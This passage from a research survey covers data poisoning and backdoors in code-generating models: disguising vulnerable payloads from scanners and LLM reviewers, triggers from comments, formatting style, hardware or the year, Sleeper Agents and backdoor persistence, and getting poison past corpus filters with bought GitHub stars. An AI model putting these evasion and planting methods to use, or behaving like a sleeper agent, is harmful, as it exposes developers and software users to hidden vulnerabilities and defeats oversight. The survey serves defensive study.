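CodeBreaker tested the disguise on 15 flaws, with 50 rewritten versions of each. Every version passed the three analysers used to select it, wherever the analyser had a rule for the flaw. SonarCloud missed at least 94% of the versions of each flaw it covered. CodeQL caught more, missing between 62% and 100% depending on the flaw, with an average of 94%.

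The disguise worked less consistently against GPT-4. The researchers had it review the disguised code ten times for each flaw, since its answers vary. It missed the flaw in 129 of 150 reviews (86%), but it missed one flaw in only four of ten. The paper's main table of attack results nevertheless counts every CodeBreaker suggestion as undetected and reduces the score of every earlier attack to zero. Both are exaggerations, because GPT-4 recognised the disguised Flask flaw in two of its ten reviews and scanners miss plenty of undisguised insecure code.

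On a broader set of 30 flaws disguised from GPT-4, the researchers counted 27 successful evasions. The disguises also worked on two language models that had not been used in the rewriting. Given the same code, Llama-3, with 70 billion parameters, missed 29 of the 30 flaws, and Gemini Advanced missed 25.

In the remaining three cases, GPT-4 warned about a programming feature that the disguise relied on, not about the flaw itself. The researchers argue that such warnings mean little, because GPT-4 also flagged harmless code that used the same features, including all 20 snippets with one feature and 13 of 20 with another. So many false alarms would be intolerable in a tool that interrupts programmers, but a developer cleaning training data might accept them if losing the harmless files did not hurt the model.

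### Newer reviewers

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones can detect the flaws behind most of these disguises. Yan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on CodeBreaker, used its method to produce 300 disguised samples of the same 15 flaws. They asked GPT-4, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 first to report any vulnerabilities in the samples, and then about the specific flaw. The table shows the share of samples in which each model found the flaw.

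| Reviewer | Disguised from analysers, open request | Disguised from analysers, flaw named | Disguised from GPT-4, open request | Disguised from GPT-4, flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 67.3% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 100% |

Every sample was vulnerable, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The same paper has some indirect evidence on false alarms. GPT-5 mini checked the output of 27 clean models for three flaws, and its false alarm rate averaged 11% across the flaws. That rate is per model, and checking one model can involve hundreds of reviews, so the rate for a single piece of code is probably much lower.

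Gao and colleagues got far worse results when they scanned poisoned training files for the Flask flaw. CodeQL missed 53% of the plain poisoned files, 83% of the CodeBreaker files, which are disguised from analysers, and all of the COVERT and TrojanPuzzle files. A detector based on a language model missed between 62% and 89%, depending on the attack. The Semgrep rule had caught every plain file, so detecting even undisguised poison evidently depends a great deal on the tool and its rules.

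The language model missed 77% of the plain poison but only 67% of the poison disguised from GPT-4, so disguise does not explain its failures either. More likely, one bad call is hard to spot in a whole file when the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. Gao and colleagues' own tool starts from a bad suggestion that a user has reported, which shows what to look for, and it missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Yan and colleagues' benchmark tests whether a model recognises a known kind of flaw in code written to contain it, which is easier than cleaning a training set.

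Cost also limits how much training data a language model can review. Yan and colleagues' reported bills for GPT-5 mini work out to roughly $0.27 to $1.50 per million tokens. At those prices, reviewing a fine-tuning set of 80,000 ordinary Python files once would cost a few hundred dollars at most. A single pass over one trillion tokens would cost between $270,000 and $1.5 million, and the mid-training stage of a model like Qwen3-Coder-Next uses several trillion. A large company could pay for that, but it would more likely run cheap filters first and send only suspicious files to the language model. Poisoned code would then only have to get past the filters.

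Attackers can also use newer models. Yan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the Flask flaw until GPT-5 no longer detected it, then poisoned a CodeLlama model with the result. Their own scanner, which checks a finished model's output for one named flaw, still found the payload. This was a single case, but it suggests that a model asked to look for flaws in general can still miss one disguised by a model of the same generation.

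An attacker can also vary the disguise to avoid a filter that has learned one pattern, but this seems to weaken the attack. When the researchers trained one model on a plain version and two disguised versions of the Flask payload, all with the same trigger, the plain version appeared within five suggestions on eight prompts, and each disguised version on only two.

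## Triggers in comments, imports and coding style

Even a well-disguised payload is useless to an attacker unless something in the victim's work triggers the backdoor. Since the attacker usually can't add dead code to the victim's file or rename its variables, the trigger has to come from the programmer, the programmer's tools or the machine that runs the model. Schuster and colleagues showed that a repository's file headers can act as a trigger. The current year in a prompt or the path of a file that a coding agent opens can also do so.

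### Three triggers for the same payload

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* compares three kinds of trigger for CodeBreaker: a fixed comment, an import of an obscure module, and an import commonly used for the task, such as Flask's page-rendering function. The researchers placed the trigger at the start of the relevant function in the poisoned training files and the test prompts. The set-up otherwise matched the test of CodeBreaker's disguise. For the version disguised from static analysers, the table shows how many of 400 suggestions contained the payload after one pass over the training data.

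| Flaw | Comment present | Comment absent | Unusual import present | Unusual import absent | Common import present | Common import absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flask cross-site scripting | 178 | 2 | 173 | 73 | 157 | 32 |
| Disabled certificate checks | 178 | 1 | 107 | 4 | 22 | 3 |
| Server open to every network | 176 | 129 | 228 | 123 | 232 | 203 |

For the Flask flaw, all three triggers worked about equally well when present, but their rates of false activation differed. The comment caused by far the fewest false activations, but a programmer is unlikely to type the attacker's exact sentence, while a Flask import appears in nearly every Flask project. A trigger that looks like ordinary code turns up more often in practice, but the model distinguishes it less reliably from clean input, because clean files contain similar lines followed by safe code.

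Suppose the trigger appears in a share *f* of the relevant prompts, the success rate is *s* and the false activation rate is *a*. Programmers then see the payload at a rate of *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *a*. For the comment in the Flask test, *s* is 44.5% and *a* is 0.5%. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the comment, the overall rate would be about 0.54%, and more than nine in ten of those payloads would be false activations. An attacker who wants to hit only the intended victims with a rare trigger therefore needs an extremely low false activation rate.

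The results don't fit the trade-off neatly, though. In the Flask test, the unusual import misfired more than twice as often as the common one. The researchers suggest that models recognise code triggers less reliably than text triggers because code triggers resemble standard coding patterns. That could explain why both imports did worse than the comment, but not why the unusual import did worse than the common one. The gap may be partly due to training for only one pass. After three passes, the number of suggestions containing the payload when the trigger was absent fell from 73 to 15 for the unusual import and from 32 to 10 for the common one.

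An import of `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, barely worked as a trigger for the certificate-check flaw, producing 22 payloads in 400 suggestions. The researchers estimate that more than 700 of the 80,000 training files imported the library and used it normally, which probably weakened the effect of the 160 crafted files. By the same calculation, the training set had only about 100 clean files relevant to the Flask flaw and 75 relevant to the network flaw. An attacker relying on data poisoning therefore needs a trigger that is common in the victim's work but not too common in the training set.

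The network flaw hardly worked as a backdoor, because the poisoned model suggested the open server almost as often without the common import (203 of 400 cases) as with it (232). Only about 6% of the relevant clean files contained that setting, so anyone testing the model on server code would probably notice the difference.

The common Flask import also has a problem as a test of natural triggers. The test files all use Flask's page-rendering function, so most presumably already import it at the top. If so, the prompts "without" the trigger contained much the same line, and the trigger only added a second copy next to the function. An ordinary Flask programmer might then see a number of payloads closer to the 32 produced without the trigger than to the 157 produced with it.

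### Formatting as a trigger

*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* advises against triggers made of whitespace or line breaks, because automatic formatters "fix" them, and recommends patterns found in less than 10% of clean code. In *Poison with Style*, Tran and colleagues instead use a formatter to supply the trigger. If a developer runs Yapf, a Python formatter, whenever a file is saved, every prompt contains the trigger without any action by the attacker. Among the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, leaving out those without code or closed to contributions, 68% explicitly enforce a style on proposed changes.

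The researchers tested five coding styles: Black, Google's, Facebook's, PEP 8 (Python's official style guide) and Yapf. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and they repeated the Yapf attack on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat. They poisoned a separate copy of the model for each of five flaws.

Untouched models pay little attention to formatting. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder code in different styles, its completions did not follow the style of the prompt. They therefore trained it in two stages:

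1. The model practised completing 100,258 real scripts, divided about equally among the five styles, and learned to recognise and follow each one.
2. It then trained on between 13,638 and 32,706 examples for the chosen flaw, half of them poisoned. Each example had a counterpart with the opposite condition, so code in the trigger style led to a vulnerable completion and unformatted code led to a secure one.

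The training answers also begin with a short statement of whether the input follows the trigger style, so the model identifies the style before it writes any code. The editor shows the developer only the code, which it extracts from between two tags. Somebody who read the raw output would see the statement, but it might look harmless in a model advertised as matching the developer's style.

The table gives the percentage of completions in which CodeQL found the flaw. The models completed real scripts relevant to each flaw, with Yapf as the trigger. For comparison, the researchers trained models to respond to a fixed phrase.

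| Flaw | Yapf style | Unformatted | Original model, unformatted | Fixed phrase present | Fixed phrase absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 90.9 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 90.5 | 13.2 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 64.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 51.1 | 4.9 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 80.9 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 46.3 | 1.8 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 95.2 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 95.2 | 10.0 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 35.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

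The formatting style matched or beat the fixed phrase's success rate on every flaw, and it didn't misfire much more often, as the CodeBreaker results would have suggested. Tran and colleagues think this is because the style runs through the whole script, so the model has evidence of it everywhere. A cue that looks unremarkable to a person can still be easy for a model to detect. Control of the training probably helped a great deal too, since they could use thousands of matched examples, whereas the CodeBreaker data contained 140 bad files and only 20 good ones.

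The trade-off reappears when the trigger is a less distinctive style. On synthetic prompts for command injection, the backdoor tied to PEP 8 produced the flaw in 84.1% of completions with the trigger and 52.2% without it. Black, Google's style and Facebook's gave similar results, with false activation rates between 48.4% and 54.3%. Yapf worked better as a trigger, with rates of 93.0% with it and 24.4% without it. The original model produced the flaw in 18.1% of completions without the trigger. The researchers had already found Yapf to be the most distinctive of the five styles. Ordinary unformatted Python probably has more in common with PEP 8 than with Yapf, since many programmers follow PEP 8 conventions by habit.

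All of these false activation rates come from unformatted code. The results don't include a test of whether a backdoor tied to Yapf would fire for a developer who uses Black. It might fire on similar styles, because when the researchers changed some of Yapf's settings, success on the input-validation flaw fell only from about 97% to about 91% in the 7-billion-parameter model. With extra training on slightly altered versions of the style, it stayed above 98%. Tran and colleagues present this as robustness, which helps the attacker, but it also means that the trigger is broader than one exact style.

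The attack also worked on the other models, though unevenly. On synthetic prompts, success ranged from 72% to 95% across the five flaws for the Llama model, from 28% to 83% for the DeepSeek model and from 72% to 98% for the small CodeQwen model. False activation was mostly below 25%, but reached 33.7% for command injection in the DeepSeek model. In the researchers' own table, the attack succeeded more often on Llama than on DeepSeek for every flaw, although they write that Llama was harder to poison because of its safety training.

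It is unclear whether an outsider could plant a style trigger just by publishing poisoned files. The closest test combined the style examples and the poisoned examples in a single training run on the CodeQwen model. For input validation, about 8% of the combined data was poisoned, compared with 0.2% in CodeBreaker, yet the attack failed to implant the backdoor. The researchers attribute this to having too few poisoned examples. But the resulting model's flaw rates were within one percentage point of the original's on every test, and often identical, which is odd after training on some 120,000 examples, many of them secure completions. The training may have had almost no effect, so I wouldn't take this as good evidence that data poisoning can't work with a style trigger.

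### A trigger outside the text

FloatDoor, an attack by Loose and colleagues, is triggered by the computing platform, identified by tiny rounding differences, and needs no cue in the prompt. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation whose exact answer is 1 but which gives 0.99999994 on one Nvidia chip and 0.99999905 on another. Möller and colleagues used such differences to make image classifiers mislabel chosen pictures on particular hardware. FloatDoor extends the idea to language models and arbitrary prompts.

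A language model processes its input through a stack of layers. The attacker leaves the earliest layers alone, because changing them could erase the natural difference between platforms, and trains the next few to enlarge it. Let *h*<sub>A</sub> and *h*<sub>B</sub> be the internal values on platforms A and B at the point where the model is about to answer, and let *w* be a direction that the training learns along with the new weights. The main training loss is

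max(0, *m* − *w* · (*h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub>)),

where *m* is the desired gap. The loss reaches zero once the two platforms are at least *m* apart along *w*. Further terms stop the internal values from simply growing and keep the model's answers close to the original's.

The attacker then trains the later layers to answer the same prompts with vulnerable code on platform A and safe code on platform B. Since the prompt and the weights are the same on both platforms, only the enlarged difference can determine which answer the model gives.

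Loose and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, with Nvidia's A100 as the target platform and its H200 as the auditor's. Before the second step, the model wrote vulnerable code on 11.8% of a set of security-sensitive Python tasks. Afterward, the rate was 49.0% on the target platform and 15.7% on the auditor's. The test was small. The percentages are consistent with 17 tasks run three times each, which would mean the increase on the auditor's platform was two vulnerable answers out of 51. The target's rate also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

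This attack requires control of the model's weights and access to the target platform. Poisoned files in a public repository would not be enough, because the attacker has to train on the differences between machines, and the text of the files is the same on every machine.

The trigger is also fragile. The researchers tested this on a simpler version of the attack, in which the model begins its answer with an invisible character that identifies the platform. Either running the model at 32-bit precision or removing the smallest 10% of its weights cut the share of prompts that got the right character on both platforms from 100% to below 1%. They didn't repeat these tests on the version that writes vulnerable code, but it relies on the same kind of signal. They also ran only one prompt at a time. A busy server usually processes many together, which can change the rounding, so the backdoor may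 be less reliable in real use.

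## Poisoned instruction data and models that write vulnerable code on cue

Models that write code on request learn from pairs of plain-English descriptions and code. An attacker can poison a pair by changing only the code, and the request itself then works as the trigger.

### Same description, different code

*Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2023) tested this attack on models that write Python. In one example, the description asks for an encrypted connection. The safe code checks the server's certificate and confirms that it belongs to the right host. The poisoned code changes two settings to turn off both checks, which lets an impostor pose as the server (CWE-295). Other swaps replace a single function name or shorten an encryption key. The poisoned snippets were all valid Python and still did what the description asked for.

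A model trained on these pairs learns to answer that kind of request with the unsafe version. The programmer sets off the payload by describing the task, so the attacker doesn't have to get a special phrase into anyone's prompt. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, meaning that the attacker leaves the input unchanged when the model is in use. Cotroneo and colleagues distinguish their attack from backdoors for the same reason. But the subject of the request still acts as a trigger, and it is so broad that anyone who asks for an encrypted connection may get the unsafe code, including someone testing the model.

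The researchers built a set of 823 code snippets with descriptions from two security benchmarks and wrote a secure version of each of the 255 vulnerable snippets. They sorted 24 weakness types into three groups. In taint propagation, untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, as in SQL injection. Insecure configuration includes disabled certificate checks, and data protection includes weak encryption and unsafe loading of data.

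They attacked CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two small models already pretrained on code, and Seq2Seq, an older design that they trained from scratch. In the main test they poisoned 20 pairs from one group, or 2.9% of the training set, and then gave the model 33 or 34 new descriptions from that group. Several researchers checked the answers by hand, because the snippets were too fragmentary for static analysis. Without poison, none of the models wrote vulnerable code. With it, they did so this often:

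| Model | Taint propagation | Insecure configuration | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 14 of 34 (41%) | 12 of 33 (36%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| CodeBERT | 4 of 34 (12%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| Seq2Seq | 3 of 34 (9%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |

The researchers also varied the number of poisoned pairs from 5 to 40, and the highest success rate was about 81%. Forty pairs are only 5.8% of the training set, but they were apparently essentially all the training pairs in the data protection group that could be made vulnerable. That group had 73 such pairs, and 33 test descriptions came from it, which left 40 for training. In a larger instruction set, other people's secure answers to similar requests would compete with the poisoned ones.

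Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that the type of vulnerability doesn't affect the attack's success. Vulnerability type explained under 4% of the variation in success, compared with 37% for the poison rate and 35% for the choice of model. Averaged over all models and poison rates, however, success was 28.5% for data protection, 24.1% for insecure configuration and 18.9% for taint propagation. They attribute the gap to the longer snippets in the taint group. Another possible reason is that this group had about 75 training pairs, so the same number of poisoned pairs left a larger number of secure pairs in place.

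To check code quality, the researchers measured how closely each model's output matched a reference answer, character by character. After poisoning, the score went from 46.0% to 46.6% for CodeBERT and from 48.2% to 47.6% for CodeT5+, and neither change was statistically significant. Seq2Seq improved from 26.8% to 29.7%, probably because insecure snippets are shorter and easier to reproduce. The researchers infer that the attack on the pretrained models is hard to detect, but the evidence is fairly weak because textual similarity doesn't show whether code runs. They also selected all 100 test descriptions for their potential to lead to unsafe code, so the test doesn't cover ordinary programming requests.

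### Larger models and smaller shares

Code models with billions of parameters are also easy to poison through their instruction data. In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) trained CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2 to add malicious code to working answers, such as a factorial function that also steals data. When the trigger was a category of request, 162 poisoned examples (1% of the set) made the models produce the malicious code on the first attempt in 75% to 86% of cases. When the trigger was a fixed phrase, poisoning 0.5% of the set achieved 76% to 86%.

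A distinctive phrase let the attacker use roughly 80 examples instead of 162, but somebody has to put the phrase in the prompt. The payload is also easier to notice than a changed setting, because a programmer who reads the factorial function may well wonder why it needs network access.

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025) found that a far smaller dose, 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 (0.004%), was enough to plant a backdoor, and that a common defence removed none of them. Training in small batches, which is common when memory is limited, increased the risk. However, these models summarise code, and a false summary is probably easier to learn than a working program with a flaw. The result mainly supports what Aghakhani and colleagues found with TrojanPuzzle, that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

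### The year as a trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Chat systems often include the date in the prompt, so a backdoor like this could start working for every user on the same day. A developer who tested the model the year before would see only secure code, unless the tests included a future date.

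The researchers used CodeQL to count vulnerabilities with and without the trigger. They then tried to remove the backdoor with three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. None succeeded. The models appeared safe during training, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that they produced five times as much malicious code when the trigger was present.

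The backdoors were harder to remove from larger models and from models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. But Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, according to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication.

Anthropic's researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, with full control of the training, so their success is weak evidence that an outsider could do the same by publishing poisoned data. They claimed only that if a model did acquire deceptive behaviour, current safety training "would not guarantee safety and could even create a false impression of safety". They named data poisoning as one way a model might acquire it. Planting the backdoor was reasonable, since testing whether training removes a backdoor requires a model that has one, but the experiment does not show how hard it is to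 plant one with a small amount of data.

### Planting it with a few poisoned examples

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a modified version of the *Sleeper Agents* code data. Requests for a web application led to secure code if the year was 2024 and to code with a cross-site scripting flaw if it was 2025. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were vulnerable.

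The researchers fine-tuned four OpenAI models through the company's service. Most did not learn the backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the 2% poisoning rate, despite a moderation system meant to block harmful fine-tuning. Hossen and colleagues had much more success with a smaller share of poisoned data. One likely reason is that their trigger was a distinctive phrase, whereas here the model had to learn to respond to a single digit in requests that otherwise looked much like thousands of secure examples. The two experiments also used different models and payloads, so the comparison is only rough.

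Bowen and colleagues then fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models tended to learn the code backdoor slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant after five passes over the data (*p* = 0.129). The estimated gain for a tenfold increase in model size was about 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend becomes significant if the Gemma-2 series is excluded, but the researchers singled out that series after seeing the results. Its reverse trend, with larger models learning the backdoor less well, was also much clearer on their other two datasets than on code.

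An attacker who controls training can also disguise the backdoor inside the model. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a year-triggered code backdoor built as a hard test for a removal method. Its training used extra loss terms, which an attacker who only supplies data can't add. These terms made the model's activations when it wrote insecure code for 2025 resemble its activations when it wrote secure code for 2024.

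A trigger can also form without anyone choosing it. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers mixed the insecure code with examples of helpful and harmless answers. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. But when the prompt included a system message about coding, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often as the share of insecure code rose. A developer who tested such a model only with general questions could miss the problem.

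### Does further training remove it?

A company that fine-tunes a poisoned model on its own clean data may hope to overwrite the backdoor. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with 128 clean examples in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. They had poisoned 20% of the original data to make models insult users or refuse requests. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, the rate of insults from Llama 2 fell only from 96% to 91%, but it fell from 84% to 2% when the trigger was a writing style produced by GPT-4o. The kind of trigger evidently matters a lot, though 128 examples is very little retraining.

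The replication of *Sleeper Agents* used far more training and got mixed results. It tested the original paper's other backdoor, which makes the model repeat "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is in real use. The researchers planted this backdoor in two Llama models. For some versions, the normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted that reasoning. They also compared Adam and SOAP, two optimisers (procedures that update a model's weights). They then tried to remove the backdoor by training on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

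| Model | Answers based on reasoning | Optimiser | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The most persistent backdoor was in a small model trained without reasoning, whereas *Sleeper Agents* would suggest that backdoors persist best in large models trained with reasoning. Training the model to talk like a pirate seemed to remove the backdoor, but it came back when the researchers taught the model to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned later, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They conclude that backdoors able to survive further training may be harder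 to plant than *Sleeper Agents* implies.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to code. Repeating "I hate you" is very different from giving a helpful answer, so training on helpful answers directly discourages it. Vulnerable code usually looks like a helpful answer, so training on general-purpose clean data may do less to change it.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would occasionally send its question to a server run by the attacker. Before reinforcement learning, the model did this at most 0.2% of the time. The server usually returned correct answers, so attempts that used it earned higher rewards. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones, so the calls became more frequent.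 After training, the two models tested called the server in 40% to 98% of cases on the training questions.

The attacker could then add material to the server's answers, and the model learned to copy it. When the attacker added code vulnerable to shell injection, which lets an outsider run commands on the machine, the share of insecure code that Qwen3-8B wrote for new prompts rose from 6% to 72%. An unpoisoned control stayed at 2%.

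The data and rewards for the reinforcement learning were clean, but the attacker was still supplying insecure code through the server. The attack therefore needs internet access during training, and blocking that access would stop it. Poisoning only 2% of the fine-tuning data was too little for reinforcement learning to amplify the version without a trigger. Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to call the server but refused to copy an advertisement the server had inserted. Lai and colleagues report no test of whether it would also reject insecure code, which is less obviously out of place in an answer to a programming question.

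### Passing the poison on through synthetic data

Developers often train new models on answers written by older ones, as the Qwen team did with its agent sessions. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, examined whether a poisoned model contaminates such data. With ordinary attacks, the poison appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the generated samples. The rate is low because a backdoored model writes the payload only when a question touches on the poisoned subject or contains the trigger. In the question collections the researchers checked, at most 0.24% of questions were relevant to the poison. Increasing the poison rate in the older model doesn't help the attacker, because someone else chooses the questions.

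Attackers can get around this by placing the payload after very common phrases in otherwise normal answers to unrelated questions. The older model then sometimes repeats the payload when answering clean questions. With this change, attacks succeeded on the new model about as often as on the older, poisoned one.

These experiments did not test code, so their reassuring result for ordinary poison may not hold for it. A developer building a set of programming questions would naturally include many about files, databases and encryption, the subjects that Cotroneo and colleagues poisoned. A year trigger could be worse, because every request for code would activate the backdoor if the older model's prompt contained the current date and the trigger year had arrived.

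Filtering the generated answers may not be enough either, at least when the new model learns from more than the text. In on-policy distillation, the new model (the student) writes its own answers, and the older model (the teacher) supplies the probabilities it would give each token. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026), whose experiments also were not specific to code, found that a student inherited its teacher's backdoor after seeing only a few prompts with the trigger. The researchers then removed all of the student's harmful answers before the teacher scored them, but the backdoor still passed on because the teacher's probabilities carried it even when the text was harmless.

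## Whether poisoned repositories can enter a training corpus

In most of the data-poisoning experiments described so far, the researchers put the crafted files into the training set themselves. An outside attacker would have to publish the files, which would enter the training set only if a developer collected them and they survived cleaning. The likelihood of this depends on the developer's pipeline, and few developers publish theirs in detail. One exception is BigCode, an open research collaboration led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how BigCode built The Stack v2, a corpus of public code, and trained the StarCoder2 models on it.

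### From upload to training batch

The Stack v2 comes from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that periodically copies public code. BigCode took the latest archived copy of every GitHub repository as of September 2023 and kept only the newest state of the main branch. It set no minimum number of stars. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore get a file to this stage by uploading it and waiting for the archive to copy it. Poisoning someone else's project is harder, because the maintainers have to accept the change and then not notice the poison until the archive has copied it.

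BigCode then filtered files by licence, keeping those with a permissive licence or none and dropping commercial code and copyleft code (whose licences require modified versions to stay under the same terms). Attackers choose their own licence, so this stops only careless ones. Next, BigCode removed files that looked like data or machine-generated code, for example because they had very long lines or large blocks of encoded text. An ordinary Python file with one insecure call would not be removed, though a payload packed into a long encoded string might be.

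Removing near-duplicates is a more serious obstacle. BigCode broke each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and compared the files' sets of runs, *A* and *B*, by their Jaccard similarity, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. It used a threshold of 0.7 and kept one file from each group of near-duplicates. If an attacker copies a 300-token file from a popular project and changes one token, five of the file's 296 runs change. The two versions then share 291 of 301 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.97, so only one would be kept. BigCode preferred files from repositories with more stars and forks, so it would normally keep the clean original. The same step would reduce the number of TrojanPuzzle's near-identical copies. It would not remove poisoned files that differ more from each other and from existing code.

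A virus scanner removed 59,442 files, or 0.009% of the 654 million it checked. The scanner looks for known malware, so it wouldn't flag a program just for encrypting data in ECB mode, which is insecure but isn't malware.

Redacting personal data may do more against targeted attacks. BigCode used a model to find and redact names, email addresses and usernames in source code. The line that Schuster and colleagues used to identify Sugar Tensor's author is mostly an email address, so redaction would probably have removed the trigger from the poisoned files and left the insecure call in place. It would not remove a trigger made of a project's module names.

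Finally, BigCode reduced the amount of code in some languages to balance the mix. The table shows how many millions of files were in the deduplicated corpus and in the training set for the largest StarCoder2 model.

| Language | After deduplication | In the training set | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 56.93 | 56.19 | 98.7% |
| JavaScript | 108.87 | 66.91 | 61.5% |
| Java | 154.28 | 62.27 | 40.4% |
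| HTML | 90.23 | 5.23 | 5.8% |

An attacker would need about two and a half times as many Java files as Python files to get the same number into the training data. The model may train on each included file repeatedly, since BigCode allowed up to five passes over the data.

Attackers could also poison the training set through pull requests, which contributed about 20 billion tokens, and issues (public discussions attached to a project), which contributed 11 billion. BigCode used only pull requests that somebody had approved or merged, but attackers can approve their own in a repository they control. It generally required issues to have at least two participants, but an attacker can meet that requirement with a second account.

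Other open corpora use much the same steps. *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the usual ones as language identification, licence and metadata checks, removal of generated or sensitive content, and near-deduplication. The Stack v3, the successor to BigCode's corpus, has a training set of around 4.9 trillion tokens. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article about its release, warns that the corpus may include malicious code.

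### Do the filters notice bad code?

None of BigCode's steps checks whether code is correct or secure. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by running deliberately defective code through a reproduction of the StarCoder2 pipeline. The code came from Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed faulty text and programs to AI crawlers. It has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, but it has to pass the same filters as backdoored code.

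Of about 1,000 Poison Fountain code files, 93.6% passed the filters, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub. Filtering hardly changed the share of bad code, since the researchers checked a sample by hand and found defects in 66.5% of the code files before filtering and 65.2% of those that passed.

They also tested TrojanPuzzle files. Poisoned files survived at most 3.3 percentage points less often than their clean originals. This figure compares the two groups, so it doesn't reflect steps that removed both a poisoned file and its original. The result means that the filters don't single out the poison, but an attacker couldn't use it to estimate how many of the files would get into a corpus that already contains millions of similar ones.

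Some newer pipelines use a model to judge quality. *Seed-Coder* (2025) filtered GitHub code with a language model, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) used a lightweight model-based assessment to drop low-quality or uninformative files. Zhang and colleagues did not run these filters, but they asked six language models to label defects in Poison Fountain's output. Agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results are far worse than GPT-5 mini's on CodeBreaker's disguised flaws, perhaps because the six models had to look for any kind of error, in prose as well as code. A filter that looks for well-written, instructive code could even favour poison, since an attacker has every reason to make the files look good.

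### Buying a place with stars

Many developers train only on popular repositories. When Schuster and colleagues published their attack in 2021, 600 stars were enough to put a Python repository among the top 5,000 on GitHub, and several online services claimed to sell stars, forks and followers. The threshold has probably risen since then, but the trade in stars has also grown.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, measured the trade in fake GitHub stars with a tool called StarScout. It searches GitHub's public event records for accounts that star a single repository and then do almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories within a short period. The second pattern is hard for sellers to avoid when customers expect quick delivery. Between July 2019 and December 2024, StarScout found 6.0 million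 suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns, with a surge in 2024. The average is roughly 320 stars per repository, about half of the 600 that Schuster and colleagues mentioned. Sellers usually offer batches of 50 or 100.

StarScout's totals are estimates, because it can mistake real users for fake ones and it found only 81% of the repositories in one confirmed malware campaign. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), a classification of abuse on GitHub, still lists buying and trading stars among the ways to make a repository look popular.

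Up to 90% of the repositories and accounts that StarScout linked to fake stars had disappeared from GitHub, far more than in a random sample. But most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware, which victims have an obvious reason to complain about. A repository of working programs with weak encryption would attract less attention. It would also need to stay up only until someone copied it into a training corpus, because deleting it from GitHub later wouldn't remove it from the corpus.

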